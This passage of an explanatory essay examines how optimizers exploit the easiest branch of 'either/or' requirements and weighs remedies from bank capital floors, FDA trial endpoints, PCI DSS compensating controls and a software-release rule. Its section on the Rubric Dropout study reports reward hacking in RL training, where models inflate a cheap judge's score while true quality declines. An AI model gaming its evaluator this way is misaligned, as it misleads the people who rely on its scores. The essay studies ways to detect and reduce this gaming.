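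European supervisors disagree about whether the floor is still necessary. *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) reports resistance from supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands. According to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), making the temporary relief permanent would reduce the floor's effect by 2033 more than the other options would. In December, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reported a French supervisor's argument that repairs to the models had already dealt with the unexplained variation.

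The European Central Bank's review of models from 2016 to 2021 produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion. Arnal and Lannoo maintain that material variation remained afterwards. The 2013 exercise can't show whether they are right, because it came before the review. Repeating the exercise would provide much better evidence than either side's assurances.

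### Paying less for the weak branch, or testing it harder

A designer can keep a weak branch but reward it less. If branch A takes 10 units of effort and branch B takes 3, the optimizer will choose A only if its reward, measured in the same units, is more than 7 higher than B's. In training, the comparison uses pass rates instead of effort. If a weak strategy passes 80% of the time and a demanding one passes 30% of the time, training favours the demanding one only if the reward for a weak pass is less than 0.375 of the reward for a demanding pass.

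This remedy still lets anyone with a strong reason to use B do so, but the designer has to know the costs. A firm for which A costs 20 will still take B when the difference in pay is 7, and a larger difference may penalize firms for which B was the sensible choice. In training, the judge also has to identify which strategy an answer used in order to reward the strategies differently.

Another option is to make the test for each alternative stricter, as clinical trials do. The FDA gives the example of a burn treatment that might speed up healing or reduce scarring, either of which would be enough to support approval. Each endpoint gives a useless drug another chance to succeed by luck. If a trial has five independent endpoints and allows a 5% chance of a false positive on each, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Allowing only 1% for each endpoint lowers the total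 to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. This is the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% allowance equally among the endpoints and keeps the total at or below 5% even when they are not independent.

Testing each of the five endpoints at the 1% level instead of 5% raises the risk of missing a real effect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level has only about a 59% chance at the 1% level, and needs roughly 49% more patients to get back to 80%. This mainly affects drugs that improve only one endpoint, because a drug that improves all five has five chances to succeed. The Holm procedure recovers part of the lost ability to detect effects by relaxing the threshold each time an endpoint passes. After the strongest result passes at 1%, the next has to pass only at 1.25%, and the last has to pass only at 5% if all the others have passed.

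The 5% allowance doesn't have to be divided equally. With four endpoints, a sponsor could divide it into 2%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%. Giving the least important endpoint the smallest share would make the weakest branch the hardest to pass. But the FDA lets sponsors consider the likelihood of success as well as clinical importance, so the largest share may go to the endpoint that is easiest to pass.

Dividing the allowance controls false positives, but it doesn't make the endpoints equally valuable. A related problem arises when a trial counts several kinds of event as one endpoint. In RENAAL, a trial of a drug for kidney disease in diabetics, the endpoint was a doubling of a blood marker, kidney failure or death, whichever came first. The doubling accounted for 52% of first events and death for 29%. Such a trial could succeed mainly through the least serious event, even if a more serious one became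 more common. The FDA therefore wants sponsors to examine and report each component separately.

### Letting the checker choose

In the logicians' game, letting the attacker choose which alternative to test turns "or" into "and". A checker can get much of the same effect by waiting until the work is done and then picking an alternative to test at random.

Suppose a pass earns 30, and an optimizer that has already met the weak branch can meet the demanding one for another 10. Under an ordinary "or", the extra work earns nothing. Now suppose that the checker tosses a coin and examines only the branch it selects. An optimizer that stops at the weak branch expects 15. If it meets both branches, it is sure of 30 and keeps 20 after the extra cost. In general, if the reward is R, the extra cost is c and the checker selects the demanding branch with probability q, the extra work is worthwhile when

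qR > c

With a reward of 30 and a cost of 10, the checker has to select the demanding branch more than a third of the time. If the cost were 20, a coin toss would no longer be enough. The checker could select the demanding branch more than two-thirds of the time, or keep the coin toss and impose a penalty of more than 10 for failure.

Exams work this way. Students who know that an exam will cover two topics out of ten, but not which two, have a reason to study all ten, and the examiner marks only two answers. The main advantage over requiring both branches is that the checker has less work to do.

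A random draw, however, burdens the optimizer almost as much as "A and B" does, and someone who can meet only one branch will fail half the time. It is therefore a bad choice when the branches exist because people's circumstances differ. It also fails if the optimizer can learn the result in advance or try again. With three attempts, work that meets only the weak branch has an 87.5% chance of passing.

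### Hiding criteria during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a method that looks similar. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GRPO and rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria. At each training step, the method removes a random share of the criteria from the reward but keeps at least three. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

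GPT-4o-mini provided the training rewards. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model on separate benchmarks. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, too much to use for every training answer. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8B medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

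| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The best scores during training were about the same with and without it, so a developer who could afford the stronger judge might do nearly as well by stopping training at the peak. In the 8B medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria produced a slightly worse model than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. The opposite strategy, giving more weight to the criteria on which the model's answers differed most, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

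The smaller gains could be due to chance. Most settings had only one training run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, which is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The 8B science model's gains of six and seven points are more convincing because they are larger than the difference between those two runs, though they also come from single runs.

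Redundant criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria as a block, which raises that chance to 50%. In the comparisons they chose, this improved the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is again for the 4B medical model, and comparing the other pair of runs gives a loss of 1.1 points instead.

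Dropout's resemblance to the random draw is partly superficial. The coin toss raises the value of also meeting the demanding branch from 0 to 15, whereas dropout leaves the relative value of the criteria unchanged on average. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, its expected contribution to the reward falls by half, and GRPO's scaling cancels this uniform change. Easy points can therefore still make up for a missing recommendation.

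Any benefit must come from the randomness itself. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that dropout adds the most noise to the reward when an answer's advantage depends on one criterion. This would slow the learning of narrow tricks more than broad improvement. The model also doesn't need to anticipate the draw, as the optimizer does with the coin toss.

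### Declaring the route in advance

A company that is allowed to try several safety arguments and present whichever one works will get more unsafe systems accepted than a company that commits to one argument beforehand. The remedy is to make optimizers name their branch before they know the results. The FDA, for example, expects drug companies to specify all primary and secondary endpoints and their analyses in advance, and not to change the plan after learning which patients received the drug and analysing the data.

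Requiring a company to declare its branch in advance can penalize an honest mistake. If the burn treatment's sponsor names only healing speed and the drug turns out to reduce scarring, the sponsor may need another trial. Naming both endpoints avoids that risk, but each then gets a smaller error allowance. Declaration fails if a company can secretly run the checks first and then declare the branch it has already passed. To prevent this, the checker needs either a record of earlier attempts or control over when the checks take place.

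### Putting the burden on whoever claims equivalence

Equivalence clauses can't list their branches in advance, so the conditions for accepting a substitute have to do the work. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, has unusually explicit ones. The standard applies to organizations that handle payment-card data. An organization that can't meet a requirement may use a "compensating control", on these conditions:

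1. A legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting the requirement as written.
2. The substitute matches the intent and rigour of the original and gives a similar level of defence.
3. The substitute goes beyond what the standard already demands for the same item.
4. It deals with any additional risk from not following the original requirement.
5. It works now and in future, so it can't excuse a task that the organization missed in the past.

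The third condition stops an organization from counting the same work twice. For instance, administrators' passwords must be encrypted when sent over a network. An organization can't offer long passwords and account lockouts instead, because the standard already requires them and they don't stop an eavesdropper from reading an unencrypted password. By contrast, if a supplier has not yet released a security update, an organization might isolate the affected part of its network, limit which devices can reach it and monitor all traffic to it.

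The organization must also explain on a worksheet how it tested the substitute and will maintain it. An assessor reviews the substitute every year, always against the risk that the original requirement addressed. Small losses therefore can't build up from one substitute to the next, as they could along a chain of medical devices.

An organization that could meet a requirement but prefers another method must use a separate route called the customized approach. The organization has to analyse the risks, test its method and keep monitoring it, and the assessor then devises further tests. The approach is not available for some requirements or for organizations that assess themselves. In *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, the Council stresses that assessors may not assess controls they helped design. Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS* (2026) dates that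 announcement to June 10, 2026, and adds that the customized approach is not meant to be a simpler alternative.

Meeting these conditions takes time and expertise, which favours large organizations. A "business constraint" might be little more than a wish to save money, and a generous assessor could interpret "similar" loosely. An organization could also look for a lenient assessor, even if assessors are banned from checking their own designs.

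### Recording which branch people use

Recording which branch each party uses takes little effort compared with the other remedies. PCI DSS, for example, requires organizations to list their compensating controls in the assessment report, under the requirement that each one replaces. American education officials didn't ask states which restructuring option each school had chosen, so they couldn't see how many schools had chosen "other".

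If most changes go through one branch, that branch deserves a review but not automatic removal, since an easy branch can also be a good one. Comparing the branches' results can mislead, because programmers may send their simplest changes for sign-off and their hardest ones to the tests. A fairer check is to run the full tests on a random sample of signed-off changes. If 6 out of 50 fail, the team can estimate that roughly 5% to 24% of all signed-off changes would fail.

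Records can also hide a weak branch. If a review starts only when one branch takes half the traffic, three nearly identical branches with 30% each won't trigger it, so the checker should group similar branches before counting. Someone also needs the authority to change the rule, because otherwise the records are useless.

### A procedure for the release rule

Someone writing a disjunctive requirement can combine these remedies in the following order. The figures continue the code-release example, and the new ones are also invented.

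1. **State the purpose and list every way to pass.** The purpose is that customers receive working software. The list includes the tests and the signature of each of the twelve engineers, but also a signature obtained after the tests have failed and any permission on another page of the manual.
2. **Estimate what each branch costs and secures.** Sign-off is much quicker than the full tests but stops fewer than half as many faulty changes.
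3. **Find out who needs the weak branch.** Suppose the team finds that about one change in ten is an urgent repair that can't wait three hours. The other users of sign-off are only saving time, so the team limits it to urgent repairs.
4. **Add a floor that everyone can afford.** The team picks the most important tests from the full suite. This short set takes ten minutes, stops 70% of faulty changes and wrongly blocks 1% of good ones. No change may skip it, and the release system enforces this, as tool checks did for the shop's agents.
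5. **Take the remaining choices away from the optimizer.** The release system, not the programmer, picks the engineer who signs, at random from those who know that part of the code.
6. **Fix the route and the burden of proof.** The programmer declares a change urgent before any test runs and writes down why. A change that fails the full suite can't switch to the urgent route. If the programmer thinks that a test is wrong, they must show this to a second engineer and correct the test.
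7. **Check afterwards and keep count.** The full suite runs on every urgent change after its release. The team reviews the rule if urgent changes exceed 20% of the total in any month, or if many of them fail.

The new rule requires the short tests and either the full suite or, in a declared emergency, the signature of an engineer chosen by the system. If the short tests and the engineers err independently, the emergency route releases 18% of the faulty changes sent through it (0.3 × 0.6). With one change in ten taking that route, the team releases about 11 of every 100 faulty changes, down from 64, and blocks about 42 of every 900 good ones, up from 4. Requiring both the full suite and a signature for every change would have blocked 122 of the 900 good ones.

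Programmers might still call ordinary changes urgent. If they all did this every time, the team would release 18 of every 100 faulty changes, and the monthly count would show why. The later run of the full suite would also find about two-thirds of the released faults, but only after they had reached customers.
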